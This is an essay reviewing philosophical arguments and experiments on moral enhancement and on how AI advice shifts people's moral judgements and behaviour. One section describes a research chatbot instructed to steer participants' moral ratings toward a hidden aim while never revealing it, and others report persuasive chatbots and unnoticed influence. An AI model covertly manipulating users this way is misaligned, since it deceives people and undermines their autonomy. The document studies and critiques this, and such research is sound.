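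A father could get credit for becoming calmer and also for keeping his temper on the evening his son breaks a window. He could get one kind of credit without the other. The woman in Frankfurt's thought experiment seems to deserve full credit for her decision, because the mechanism in her brain did nothing. A drug that works is a harder case because it contributes something.

### The cheapened-achievement argument

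Critics of doping in sport and of study drugs often complain that these cheapen whatever people achieve with them. Gordon, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement*, ask whether the same complaint applies to becoming a better person. They set out the argument like this:

1. If someone achieves a moral aim, such as improving herself, by using an enhancer, this undermines her achieving it through substantial effort and ability of her own.
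2. The value or praiseworthiness of a moral achievement depends on substantial effort and ability.
3. So using an enhancer undermines the value or praiseworthiness of the achievement.

The second premise is plausible in other areas. People admire someone who climbs a mountain more than someone who takes a helicopter to the top, although both get the same view. Critics of enhancement defend the first premise in several ways. Leon Kass thinks enhancers produce easy achievements that are not worth having, and Sandel thinks the credit belongs to the pharmacist. Harris and Nicholas Agar argue that people value success partly because they might have failed, and that an enhancer can remove this risk. But the treatments tested so far leave plenty of room for failure, as they do for the freedom to fall.

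Gordon and colleagues test the argument on two imaginary women, Alison and Beth, who both lose their tempers, bear petty grudges, distrust foreigners, and cheat on their taxes and their partners. Alison spends years reading, reflecting and practising until she becomes a much better person. Beth doesn't want to make the effort, so she takes a pill that instantly gives her exactly the same character, equally deep and lasting. Anyone who still thinks less of Beth's improvement can see why the argument is persuasive, and Gordon and colleagues accept that it probably applies to a pill like hers.

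But this would only give Beth a reason not to take the pill, and other reasons could outweigh it. Gordon and colleagues suggest that no one should suffer mistreatment while Alison works on herself. Alison's partner, for example, might have preferred her to take the pill.

### Drugs and tools that leave work to do

Gordon and colleagues call Beth's pill a determinative enhancer, because it produces the improvement by itself. They think such pills are unrealistic and that the practical forms of moral enhancement are adjunctive, meaning they help a person who still has to do most of the work. Sparrow had objected that a reader of Tolstoy learns reasons to be less judgemental, while someone who takes a pill merely has different feelings. Gordon and colleagues reply by imagining someone who reads Tolstoy while taking a pill that makes the moral lessons clearer or more compelling.

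Psychedelics are their nearest real example. Researchers interviewed people who had taken psilocybin in a trial to help them stop smoking, and several described new reasons for stopping. One had thought about the pollution and the harm to other people's health. Another described having "remembered more of" their values rather than acquiring new ones. After the session, participants still had to act on what they had understood the next time they wanted a cigarette.

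Gordon and colleagues admit that these are selected anecdotes. They also cite reports of people who stayed authoritarian or became radicalised after taking psychedelics. They treat these reports as evidence for their view, because a drug that can lead in such different directions does not determine the result. That is true, but it is an awkward defence of the drugs, because it implies that users can claim more credit when a drug improves people less reliably.

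Virtual reality is their second example. A headset can give someone a vivid sense of being in another person's situation, which she can then think about. In one experiment, a virtual-reality film about refugee children shifted viewers' moral reasoning away from personal interest and towards general principles, though it did not directly increase their empathy or compassion compared with a control film. Gordon and colleagues welcome such results because the viewers still had to reason for themselves. Lara and Deckers's Socratic advisor requires even more reasoning from its users, who get nothing from its questions unless they try to answer them. Gordon and colleagues conclude that the first premise is false for adjunctive enhancers, so the argument fails against the kinds of enhancement most worth pursuing.

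They are right about people who put in the effort, but whether an enhancer is adjunctive depends on its user as well as its design. A lottery winner who asks a chatbot how much to give away and copies the answer has put in about as much effort as Beth.

A treatment can also be determinative in one respect and adjunctive in another. Gordon and colleagues describe a person with ADHD who has violent outbursts and becomes slower to anger on methylphenidate. He can't take much credit for the slower temper, apart from having decided to seek help. But he now has time to consider what his anger would lead to, and he can take credit for what he does with that time. The drug therefore reduces his credit for only a small part of his improvement. The same would apply to a violent man if sertraline turned out to make him less impulsive.

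A drug or a good question might let someone see the moral point at once, without a struggle. Gordon and colleagues argue that such a person can still deserve praise. They draw on an idea that Maslen, Savulescu and a colleague developed for sport, that praise depends on commitment to a worthwhile goal that involves sacrifice, rather than on effort. Their example, from Jean-Paul Sartre, is the choice between fighting for the French Resistance and staying at home to look after one's mother. Someone might decide in a moment and still deserve praise, because either choice means giving up something important.

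This seems correct, but if credit depends on what someone gives up, Beth also deserves a good deal of it for knowingly giving up her affairs and the money she saved by cheating on her taxes. The pill also stopped her wanting these things, but Alison no longer wants them either, after all her practice, so this doesn't show that Beth gave up nothing. Alison still deserves more credit for the years she spent changing. If both women later give £40 to charity for the same reasons, though, it is hard to see why Alison's £40 should earn more praise.

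### Who gets the credit

Yuxin Liu and Adam Moore, two of the psychologists who doubted that users have stable values to give an advisor, later helped to compare the two routes directly. *Artificial Moral Advisor and Moral Enhancement* (Liu, Moore and Wilks, 2024) surveyed 301 people in the UK about using an artificial moral advisor, a drug, a brain implant, an implant under the skin or gene therapy to improve a person's patience, courage, humility, generosity or honesty. The researchers told participants that all of these technologies were safe and voluntary. In one story, Sam's co-worker fails to deliver his part of an important report. Sam would once have lashed out, but after using the advisor he easily thinks of reasons for the delay that are not the co-worker's fault.

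Participants found the advisor more morally acceptable than the biomedical methods. They were less accepting of a method the more they thought it altered a person's biology, and more accepting if they thought it worked well.

In their summary, Liu and colleagues wrote that the advisor led to "greater attribution of moral responsibility". This seems to mean that participants gave the extra responsibility to the advisor, not that they gave its users more credit. In the same summary, they describe biomedically enhanced people as "almost entirely self-responsible" and ask whether people might make AI a scapegoat, and both remarks fit this reading. The titles of later presentations also support it. Liu lists a poster from September 2024 according to which advisors "diminish perceived responsibility for good deeds", and the University of Basel's *Bioxphi 25 program Flyer* (2025) lists a talk called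 "AI Moral Enhancement Gains Approval but Undermines Moral Responsibility".

In Liu's research on moral enhancement, participants almost certainly held a person less responsible for good deeds if an advisor had helped than if a drug or an implant had. Liu still listed the research as a working paper in mid-2025, so the direction of the result is safer to rely on than its size.

This is nearly the opposite of what the cheapened-achievement argument implies. Sandel would give the credit to the pharmacist, but most participants apparently left it with the patient. Gordon and colleagues think talking to a Socratic advisor leaves the user's credit intact, whereas these participants took some of it away. However, the advisor in the survey gave advice and did not just ask questions. One possible explanation is that people can imagine sharing responsibility with something that offers them ideas,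 but not with a pill. Another is that participants were judging Sam's patience with the co-worker rather than how hard Sam had worked to become patient.

### Blame after good and bad advice

Advice might serve as an excuse for bad acts. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, tested this with real money. They asked 60 people to choose between keeping 100 points, worth £4, and keeping 60 while 40 went to a carbon-offset programme. Some first read advice to choose one option or the other, written either by a person or by GPT-4. Then 633 Americans decided whether to punish the choices. Each could spend up to 20 of their own points, and each point spent took three from the chooser. They knew what the advice had recommended and whether a person or an AI had written it, but they did not read it. They also divided responsibility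 between the chooser and the advisor on a scale from 0 (chooser fully responsible) to 100 (advisor fully responsible).

| Advice before a selfish choice | Average points spent on punishment | Responsibility score (100 = all the advisor's) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4 | Not applicable |
| Be selfish, from a person | 4.4 | 37.8 |
| Be selfish, from an AI | 4.3 | 35.7 |
| Be generous, from a person | 6.2 | 15.9 |
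| Be generous, from an AI | 6.0 | 16.6 |

Following selfish advice was a weak excuse, reducing the fine by about a fifth, from roughly 65p to 52p. Ignoring good advice counted against people. A lottery winner who kept everything after her advisor suggested giving £60 would probably look more selfish than one who kept everything without asking for advice. That might encourage her to follow the advice, or discourage her from asking for it.

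Whether the advice came from a person or an AI made no detectable difference to punishment. Participants did rate people who followed AI advice as slightly more responsible than people who followed human advice, by about two points out of 100. Leib and colleagues suggest that this difference may have been too small for participants to pay to act on it. They also point out that the responsibility question made participants think about the advisor, whereas the punishment task concerned only the person who chose.

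When people in the experiment followed generous advice, participants assigned 37.5 points of the responsibility to a human advisor and 35 to an AI, about as much as when people followed selfish advice. This fits the likely direction of Liu and colleagues' result, since an advisor again took a share of the responsibility for a good deed. But the person who chose kept most of it. People who expect AI to take more of the blame than this, as some may when they delegate cheating to it, could be disappointed.

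### Which methods people accept

Specker, Schermer and Reiner (2017), in *Public Attitudes Towards Moral Enhancement. Evidence that Means Matter Morally*, asked 293 Americans about a 13-year-old who was bullying another pupil. A school programme would increase the bully's empathy with a daily pill or a daily video game for four weeks. The researchers described the two as equally safe and effective. To make the pill seem as harmless as possible, they said it was based on the natural hormone oxytocin.

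On a 0-to-100 scale, support for the bully taking part was 42 points lower for the pill than for the game. The gap was about the same when the programme was compulsory for the bully or for all children. It fell to 27 points when the programme was for children a test had identified as likely future bullies.

Participants were also about 13 points more willing to require the pill for someone else's child than for their own, although the confidence interval ran from 2 to 23. Douglas had argued that moral enhancement mainly benefits other people. If so, parents have a reason to prefer that other people's children take the risks.

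The 42-point gap is very large, but it does not show that participants worried that the pill would devalue moral achievement. Specker and colleagues discuss the view that education engages a person's reasons while a drug bypasses them, which might explain part of the gap. Yet a video game could also bypass a child's reasons. Participants may have disliked giving medicine to a healthy child, or doubted that the pill was as safe as the game. They were also judging a hypothetical success, since oxytocin has no reliable effect of this kind.

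There is little other evidence about moral bioenhancement. *What drives public attitudes towards moral bioenhancement and why it matters* found only a couple of earlier studies, all of them American. Research on brain devices in general gives similar results. In *Public attitudes towards neurotechnology*, participants found the devices less acceptable for enhancement than for treatment, and less acceptable if invasive. A drug to control temper might therefore get much more support for violent patients than for people of ordinary irritability.

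Public acceptance of AI also depends on its job. People tend to resist letting AI make moral decisions, but *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies in which consumers rated AI more favourably than humans when it only upheld moral rules that others had already settled. A clothing company, for example, could use AI to check its suppliers for forced labour without having it decide whether forced labour is wrong. Consumers preferred AI in this role because they assumed that it had no ulterior motives, whereas a human inspector might take a bribe or give in to the sales department.

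This suggests that people might welcome an advisor more if it reminds them of a pledge they have already made than if it tells them how much they owe to strangers. But these consumers were judging how companies enforce rules, and people may like an incorruptible enforcer less when the rules apply to them. People may also forget that the firm selling the advisor has its own motives. They can also accept an advisor without trusting it. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* reports that people trusted AI moral advisors less than humans who gave the same advice.

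### What surveys can show about responsibility

Survey questions about responsibility can combine several different notions. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) describes a survey about judges who received advice on bail from an AI program or from another judge. The researchers divided responsibility into eight notions and asked, for example, whether the advisor had the authority to prevent further offences, whether it should justify its advice, and whether it should compensate people harmed by a reoffence. The answers can differ, since a judge might deserve all the blame for a careless decision even if the company that sold the program ought to pay the victim.

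The scale that Leib and colleagues used has a further limitation. The more responsibility participants gave to the advisor, the less they could give to the person who chose. In real life, two people can each be fully responsible for the same act, such as a burglary they commit together.

Answers can also depend on morally irrelevant details, such as the order of the questions. In the research on brain devices, participants found brain-computer interfaces more acceptable when they were asked about acceptability before they were asked whether they would use one.

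Even a perfect survey would measure only how much credit people give, not how much anyone deserves. What someone deserves depends on the facts of the case, such as whether Sam understood why the co-worker deserved patience and whether he could still have lashed out. Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues argue in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* that AI aids can either extend their users' capacities as moral agents or undermine their autonomy and so reduce their responsibility. A poll could not show which had happened to Sam. If most people believed that a man on antidepressants deserved no credit for being kind to his children, they would be wrong.

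The credit and blame that people actually give still matter, because they affect how juries decide, what users try to get away with, and who is willing to admit to having had help. They could change as enhancement became common. Some critics fear that it would raise the standard for praise and leave unenhanced people behind. A man with a violent temper can now expect a little sympathy because he did not choose it. He might get much less if pharmacies sold a safe, effective remedy and he chose not to take it.

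## How AI advice changes moral judgement

An advisor can share the credit or blame for a decision only if it influenced the person who made it. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, psychologists have run many experiments on how much AI advice influences moral judgement. In most of them, people receive advice about a hypothetical case and then say what would be right. Their judgements usually shift towards the advice, but it is less clear why this happens or how long the shift lasts.

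### Pushing a stranger off a bridge

In *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) began by asking ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They worded the question several ways and started a new conversation each time. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, and they kept three answers of each kind.

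They then recruited 1,851 US residents and showed each one of these answers and one of two versions of the trolley problem. In both versions, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch version, someone can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person instead. In the bridge version, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of using the switch and disapprove of pushing the stranger. Some participants learned that the advice came from ChatGPT, while others read the same words attributed only to a "moral advisor".

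The advice changed judgements in both versions, and in the bridge version it reversed the majority view. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) later reported the percentages in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*. When ChatGPT advised pushing the stranger, 63% of participants said it was right to push him, compared with 25% when ChatGPT advised against it. The figures for the moral advisor were 72% and 17%.

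Participants did not realise how much the advice had affected them. When asked, 80% said they would have judged the same way without it, but the answers they said they would have given still followed the advice they had read. Participants also thought that other people were easier to sway, and 79% considered themselves more ethical than the others in the experiment.

The experiment has two main weaknesses. As planned, the researchers analysed only the 767 participants (41%) who could say afterwards both who had advised them and what the advice was. The result therefore applies to people who read advice carefully, which many chatbot users do not. The experiment also had no group without advice, so it is unclear whether one piece of advice raised approval of pushing, the other lowered it, or both.

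In *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, Ikeda (2024) added a group in Japan that received no advice. Of these 111 adults, 50.5% approved of using the switch and 22.5% of pushing the stranger. Another 1,814 people received advice on one of four decisions, two of which were the trolley cases. GPT-4 wrote the advice, which Ikeda attributed to either ChatGPT or an expert. The advice changed judgements about using the switch but had no detectable effect on judgements about pushing the stranger. Each group had more than a hundred people, so Ikeda would almost certainly have detected a gap as large as the American one.

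Ikeda suggests that advice has less effect on judgements that rest on negative emotions, such as horror at pushing someone to his death. That may be true in Japan, but it does not explain why the Americans changed their minds so readily about the same case. The effect in Japan may have been smaller partly because Ikeda seems to have analysed everyone, including people who had barely read the advice. The people who received no advice also answered at a different time and alongside other questions, so they are an imperfect comparison group. The two studies show that AI advice can change moral judgements, but they do not justify expecting a 40-point effect in other cases or countries.

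### Whether reasons make a difference

ChatGPT's answers included arguments, which might have persuaded people. Krügel and colleagues tested this in the 2025 follow-up. They took one answer for pushing the stranger and one against, and showed some participants the full text and others only the sentence that gave the advice. They analysed responses from the 1,269 people who passed the same two checks as before.

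| Who gave the advice | With an argument? | Approved of pushing after advice to push | Approved of pushing after advice not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% |
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |

Participants rated ChatGPT's advice as more plausible when it came with an argument (3.95 out of 6, compared with 3.29 without one), but the argument made no detectable difference to whether they followed the advice.

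Krügel and colleagues conclude that people find moral dilemmas unpleasant, welcome any advice as an easy way out, and then find reasons for having taken it. Their evidence that people find reasons afterwards is that those who followed ChatGPT's advice rated it more plausible than those who followed the same words from a moral advisor. ChatGPT's followers may have been making up for its lack of moral authority, or they may have expected less of a chatbot in May 2023, when the experiment took place, and been pleasantly surprised. The researchers also did not measure whether the advice relieved anybody's discomfort.

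The deleted arguments were not very good, either. In their first paper, Krügel and colleagues called ChatGPT's arguments "well-phrased but not particularly deep". Most people already know that five lives are more than one, so explaining this adds little to the bare advice. A better argument on a less familiar question might have more effect.

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used more ordinary questions about whether to put oneself or other people first, the kind that come up when one slice of pizza is left. In one of their three studies, a language model defended its recommendation with good reasons, absurd reasons or none. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none, but absurd ones seemed to make the advice less persuasive, so people apparently notice when a reason is ridiculous. The researchers describe participants' attitude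 as "this advice seems good enough".

One experiment points the other way. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) adapted the psychologist Solomon Asch's studies from the 1950s, in which people gave obviously wrong answers because everyone else in the room had given them. The new experiment, run by a laboratory in Moscow, had 165 participants and used 18 dilemmas similar to the trolley problem. Some participants joined a video call with six people who secretly worked for the researchers and all gave the same scripted answers. Others heard the scripted answers from a supposed AI, either without explanation or with a sentence or two of moral justification. The AI was actually a hidden assistant playing recordings in a robotic voice. A control group answered without hearing anyone else. In 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the scripted answers went against what people normally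 consider right.

Venerina and colleagues report that the AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the human majority did, while the AI that gave only answers influenced them much less. They say a lower score on their index means more conformity. The averages were 1.12 for the human majority, 1.23 for the AI with reasons and 1.56 for the AI without them. The difference between the first two could easily be due to chance, but with only about 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

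The index itself is a bigger problem. The paper first describes a simple conformity rate, the share of the 12 dilemmas in which a participant agreed with the scripted answer. But the reported scores are the average distance between a participant's answers and the "predicted" ones, which the paper says came from the control group. The control group had heard no script, so someone whose answers were close to theirs had resisted the script, and a low score would mean less conformity. On that reading, the ranking is reversed, and the AI without reasons had the most influence.

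If "predicted" means "scripted", the researchers' conclusion stands. Their interviews support this reading. People who had heard only answers tended to dismiss the AI as soulless or badly trained, while people who had heard reasons credited it with knowing about ethics. However, the researchers offer the interviews only as illustrations. They also don't report a score for the control group, so the results don't show how far any of the three groups had moved from what people would say on their own.

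Participants also answered aloud and then privately on a form, which allows a comparison that does not depend on the index. In the group with the human majority, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the private ones, compared with 2.6% for the AI with reasons and 0.8% for the AI without them. People often went along with the other humans to avoid disapproval, which they had no reason to fear from a machine. One participant asked, "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me." People may give the same answer in public and in private either because the AI changed their minds or because they ignored it. Venerina and colleagues favour the first explanation for the AI with reasons, and they report that most people ignored the AI when it gave no reasons.

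For now, the evidence that reasons make little difference is stronger, because it comes from two teams using very different dilemmas and Krügel and colleagues' measure is easy to interpret. The Moscow result may still be real, because participants in that study heard the AI contradict ordinary morality 12 times. A person might accept one strange answer without an explanation but decide after the fifth that the machine is broken. If so, reasons might matter mainly for keeping users' confidence in an advisor that often disagrees with them.

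### Five minutes of conversation, two weeks later

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 young adults in Hong Kong discuss moral questions aloud with a chatbot, which answered in text. Each participant rated eight situations from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes a relative who does her job badly. In another, a teacher hits a sleeping pupil's hand with a ruler. After rating each situation, participants talked to the chatbot for five minutes and then rated it again. In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the situation and secretly tried to change the rating. In the other four, it chatted about something unrelated, such as whether the participant preferred dogs or cats. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all the situations again.

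The persuasive chatbot resembled a Socratic advisor but had a hidden aim. Its instructions described it as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position" and told it to raise considerations through questions and comparisons, to end each turn with a question, and never to reveal which way it was pushing. It brought up matters such as irreversible harm if someone had rated a situation below 5, and matters such as the pressure on the wrongdoer if the rating was above 5. For a rating of exactly 5, it chose a direction at random.

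| What the chatbot did | People in the analysis | First rating | After the conversation | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter view | 26 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Argued for a more lenient view | 47 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Discussed something unrelated | 47 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The ratings moved in the direction the chatbot pushed them, and the change seemed to last. But the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. Suppose a student usually thinks favouring a relative deserves about a 6, but gives it an 8 one morning because her boss has just done it. Two weeks later she will probably rate it nearer 6, whether or not she has talked to a chatbot.

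The average for the unrelated conversations can't rule this out, because it combines high and low first ratings. If the high ones fell and the low ones rose, the average would barely change and people's views would look stable. The researchers' overall measure of persuasion has the same flaw. It counts a move towards the middle as a success when the chatbot was trying to persuade, but lets upward and downward moves cancel out when it was not.

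Teng and colleagues tried to solve this problem by splitting the comparison ratings into those above 5 and those below 5. Immediately after the conversations, the ratings that the chatbot had tried to influence had changed, but neither comparison set had. This addresses the problem well for the first five minutes, although the result for leniency only just reached statistical significance.

Teng and colleagues' answer for the two-week result is much weaker. They compared the ratings given just after the conversations with those given two weeks later. The high ratings in the comparison set fell over that time, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed roughly the same. They conclude that the persuasion had lasted. But the high ratings in the comparison set also came down, only later, and without any persuasion. To show a lasting effect, they would have to compare the change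 from the first rating to the last in both sets, which they don't report. For the stricter view, the two sets did not differ reliably over the two weeks.

The experiment also does not separate the effect of persuasion from that of reflection. People who talked about cats for five minutes had little reason to rethink the manager's behaviour, so they may have repeated their earlier rating. Someone who spends five minutes discussing the manager, even with a neutral partner, might think of points on both sides and give a more moderate rating. A third chatbot that discussed the same situations without arguing for either side would have tested this.

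Teng and colleagues also say that participants were unaware of the attempt to influence them. Their evidence is that people found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, which doesn't show that they were unaware. They suggest that AI's influence may last longer than other people's, citing earlier research in which conformity to human opinions faded within about three days. Their experiment had no human advisor, so this remains speculation.

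However, a lasting effect would not be surprising. Landes, Francis and Everett describe an experiment by Costello and colleagues in which short exchanges with ChatGPT reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the reduction had not changed significantly two months later. But conspiracy theories are claims about facts, and a chatbot can supply evidence that a person remembers. It is less clear what would make a half-point softening in someone's judgement of a rude husband last.

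### Cadets who changed their minds twice

Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied advisors that people already knew. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked on simulated missions with an assistant that helped them gather intelligence and check targets. The assistant was a robot with a humanlike face for 41 of the cadets and a person for the other 21. The cadets then chose among five options in an imaginary war. The options ranged from saving all the civilians but none of the soldiers, with about six million deaths in total, to saving all the soldiers but none of the civilians, with four million.

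Each cadet made a first choice, received written advice from the assistant to minimise total deaths, and chose again. The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths, and the cadet made a final choice. Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their answer after the first advice. This included 49% of those advised by the robot and 48% of those advised by the human, although the groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference. Of those 30 cadets, 28 (93%) changed their answer again after the second advice, and about half of the 30 returned to their first choice.

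All the cadets heard the advice about total deaths first and the advice about civilians second. Before any advice, most had already leaned towards protecting civilians or favoured a compromise, so the second advice gave many of them a reason to return to their original view. Some said they had done so, and one explained a final choice by writing, "This was my original answer." Tossell and colleagues call this a "moral rebound". Alternatively, the cadets may have had no firm views and followed whatever they heard last. The researchers could have compared the two explanations if half of the cadets had heard the advice in the reverse order.

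Even so, the second advice seems to have done more than undo the first. Nineteen cadets finished more protective of civilians than they started, and one finished less protective. Some of this change might have happened without any advice, because people may grow less willing to kill civilians when they answer the same question three times. The study had no comparison group that received no advice, so it could not test this.

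The wording may also have mattered. The assistant told the cadets what to minimise, and at least one took this as an instruction, writing that they had followed its "request of minimizing death". Military training might encourage that response. Yet no more than 8% of the written explanations at either stage amounted to "just following orders". Most cadets gave reasons that fitted their current choice. Among those with a robot, the share who mentioned minimising casualties fell from 49% to 22% after the second piece of advice, while the share who mentioned protecting civilians rose from 34% to 59%.

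### People follow advisors they say they distrust

These effects are larger than we would expect if people were as suspicious of AI advice as they claim to be. The University of Kent's report that people trust AI moral advisors less than human ones is based on Myers and Everett's *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (2025), which covers four studies with 2,604 participants. Participants trusted both human and AI advisors less if the advice was utilitarian, meaning that it aimed at the best total outcome even if this required harming someone or putting strangers before family. Participants also expected AI to give such advice. Even those who agreed with an AI advisor's decision expected to disagree with the AI more often in future than with a human advisor.

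This distrust seems to do little to stop people from being persuaded. In Landes, Francis and Everett's first study, participants read advice written by a language model but attributed to either an AI or a human philosopher. They rated the human as more trustworthy but were equally persuaded by both. In the second study, participants first talked to a real language model set up to give either sensible advice or inappropriate, rambling advice. Afterwards, the bad version was just as persuasive as the sensible one. Ikeda found that general trust in AI did not predict who would follow its advice. People who habitually worry about making the wrong decision were the most likely to follow it, and they were just as ready to follow an expert.

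The cadets showed the same contradiction. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer," but the robots changed as large a share of answers as the humans did. Telling people that their advisor is a machine is therefore not a reliable safeguard against its influence, though regulators and companies might treat it as one. Krügel and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2023 and suggested teaching people to ask a chatbot for arguments on the other side.

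People's opinion of AI advice is much higher when they judge the advice itself. Landes, Francis and Everett recount that Dillion and colleagues found in 2025 that participants rated a language model's moral advice as more moral, thoughtful and correct than an expert's. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 US adults rate moral evaluations without knowing whether a person or GPT-4 had written them. Dolan (2024) reports in *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds* that people tended to find the AI's answers more virtuous and trustworthy.

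These ratings don't contradict Myers and Everett's findings, because the participants were answering different questions. Someone can rate advice highly and still not want to rely on the adviser in future, particularly if she expects it to put total welfare before her family. High ratings also don't show that the advice was right, since fluent, sympathetic writing may make advice seem wiser than it is. Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 758 people for *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* and found that those who considered chatbots more likeable and intelligent also thought them more capable of moral judgement. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with the idea that style affects the ratings.

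Someone deciding what to do about a difficult colleague or an ageing parent usually has one chatbot's answer in front of her and wants to settle the question. The quality of that answer probably affects her more than her general opinion of AI, which she may hardly think about. Most chatbots' answers are good enough to pass a quick inspection.

### Deference or learning

Advocates of AI moral advisors hope that users will learn to see moral reasons for themselves instead of deferring to the advisor. If participants in these experiments had mostly been learning in this way, advice with good reasons should have changed more minds than advice with none, but in the clearest experiments it did not. Many participants also seemed unaware that the advice had affected them, which would be odd if they had just understood something new.

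Nor was it ordinary deference, as when a patient defers to a doctor because she thinks the doctor knows more than she does. Landes, Francis and Everett expected that if people were deferring, they would be more persuaded by advisors that they trusted or that had performed well, but neither trust nor past performance mattered. Their participants seem to have considered each recommendation as it came, accepted it if nothing looked wrong, and rejected more recommendations when the reasons were absurd. A plausible bad answer could easily meet this low standard.

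A bare recommendation can also make people think. If a chatbot tells a man to leave the last slice of pizza for his partner, he may remember that she cooked dinner and that he has already had four slices. He has then found the reasons himself, so an experimenter would find that adding reasons to the advice made no difference. The results therefore weaken the case that people learn from the advice without ruling it out, especially on everyday questions where most people already know the relevant reasons.

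Almost all of these experiments tested advisors that recommend an answer, so they provide little evidence about honest Socratic advisors. The closest was Teng and colleagues' chatbot, which used questions to push people in a direction it concealed from them. Its immediate success suggests that asking questions does not necessarily leave the user in charge.

The experiments also measured judgements about the same cases the advisor had just discussed, so people who deferred to the advisor and people who learned from it could give the same answers. Researchers could use new cases to tell deference from learning. They could give some people a recommendation with good reasons and others the recommendation alone, then ask both groups a few weeks later to judge different situations without help. If the people who had read the reasons judged the new situations better, or could at least explain their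 judgements better, they would have learned something, even if both groups had given the same answers the first time.

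## Whether changed judgement becomes better conduct

A chatbot might convince a man that factory farming is wrong, but he might still buy mince on Friday, when he is tired and the supermarket is selling it at half price. A researcher who had asked for his opinion the day before would have recorded a success, because the man could say factory farming was wrong without giving anything up.

A person's conduct could also improve without any change of opinion. Someone who has disapproved of factory farming for years but still eats meat might cut back more after learning to cook lentils than after hearing another argument. Researchers interested in conduct therefore have to measure it directly. Most of them use incentivised decisions, experimental choices with real money at stake for the participant or for others, so that looking generous costs participants money.

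### A trusted advisor and no extra giving

Maier and colleagues' £97 lottery is the most direct test of whether talking to an ordinary chatbot makes people more generous. Of the 572 participants, 423 decided how to split the prize with the charity, and the rest served as human advisors. Before deciding, some people had a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some chatted with a human advisor, and some received no advice. The researchers described the decision to the chatbot and told it to stay on topic, but did not tell it to encourage giving.

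| Advisor | Average gift out of £97 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI | £25.80 | £21.90 to £29.70 |
| Another participant | £28.30 | £24.50 to £32.20 |
| None | £30.40 | £26.20 to £34.50 |

The people who talked to the AI gave the least, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The results are compatible with the AI having any effect from reducing gifts by about £10 to raising them by about £1. The experiment therefore can't show whether the chatbot made people slightly less generous, but it is fairly good evidence that it didn't make them much more generous.

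Participants nevertheless rated the AI's trustworthiness at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.4 for the human advisors, and found its advice much more convincing. It also wrote about eight times as many words per conversation. But the amount participants had named before the conversation accounted for roughly two-thirds of the variation in their final gifts.

Naming an amount first may have made people harder to influence. Someone who has just told the researchers £20 may stick to £20 to be consistent, even though the figure was not binding. The people without an advisor decided only once, so the experiment does not show how much this mattered. A chatbot might have more effect on a person who has not yet thought of a number.

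Another explanation is that the AI did not ask people to give much. When the researchers put the decision to the model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it suggested an amount about 64% of the time, and the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisors' £35.90. Maier and colleagues think the model adapted to each user's point of view. It almost never openly challenged anyone's plan. A developer who had tested the model only with direct questions would have expected it to urge everyone to donate the full amount.

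The experiment did not ask participants how much they thought they ought to give, so it can't show that their judgement changed while their conduct stayed the same. Perhaps neither changed. It does show that people can find an advisor convincing and still do what they were going to do. Participants did so even though they had little to lose, since each was giving away part of a prize that she would probably never win.

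### Chatbots with a cause to promote

A chatbot instructed to change what people do can succeed. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. AI models talked to participants for about seven minutes and tried to get them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to another website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something neutral.

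The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, they also raised the share of a small cash bonus that participants gave to the organisation by 4.9 percentage points, or about 8p.

The researchers also measured opinions to check whether the chatbots that changed people's minds most got the most signatures. They tested 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment and eight persuasive strategies in the second. The correlation between the effect on opinion and the effect on signing was close to zero in the first (0.05) and small in the second (0.18). Telling people facts about the issue changed opinions more than any other strategy but produced the smallest increase in signing, 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act produced 21.2 points, and a chatbot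 that could mix all the strategies produced 23.7.

The experiments compared so few versions that they could easily have missed a moderate correlation. All eight strategies also worked fairly well, so there was little difference in signing to explain. The more informative result is that opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the petition, whereas the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

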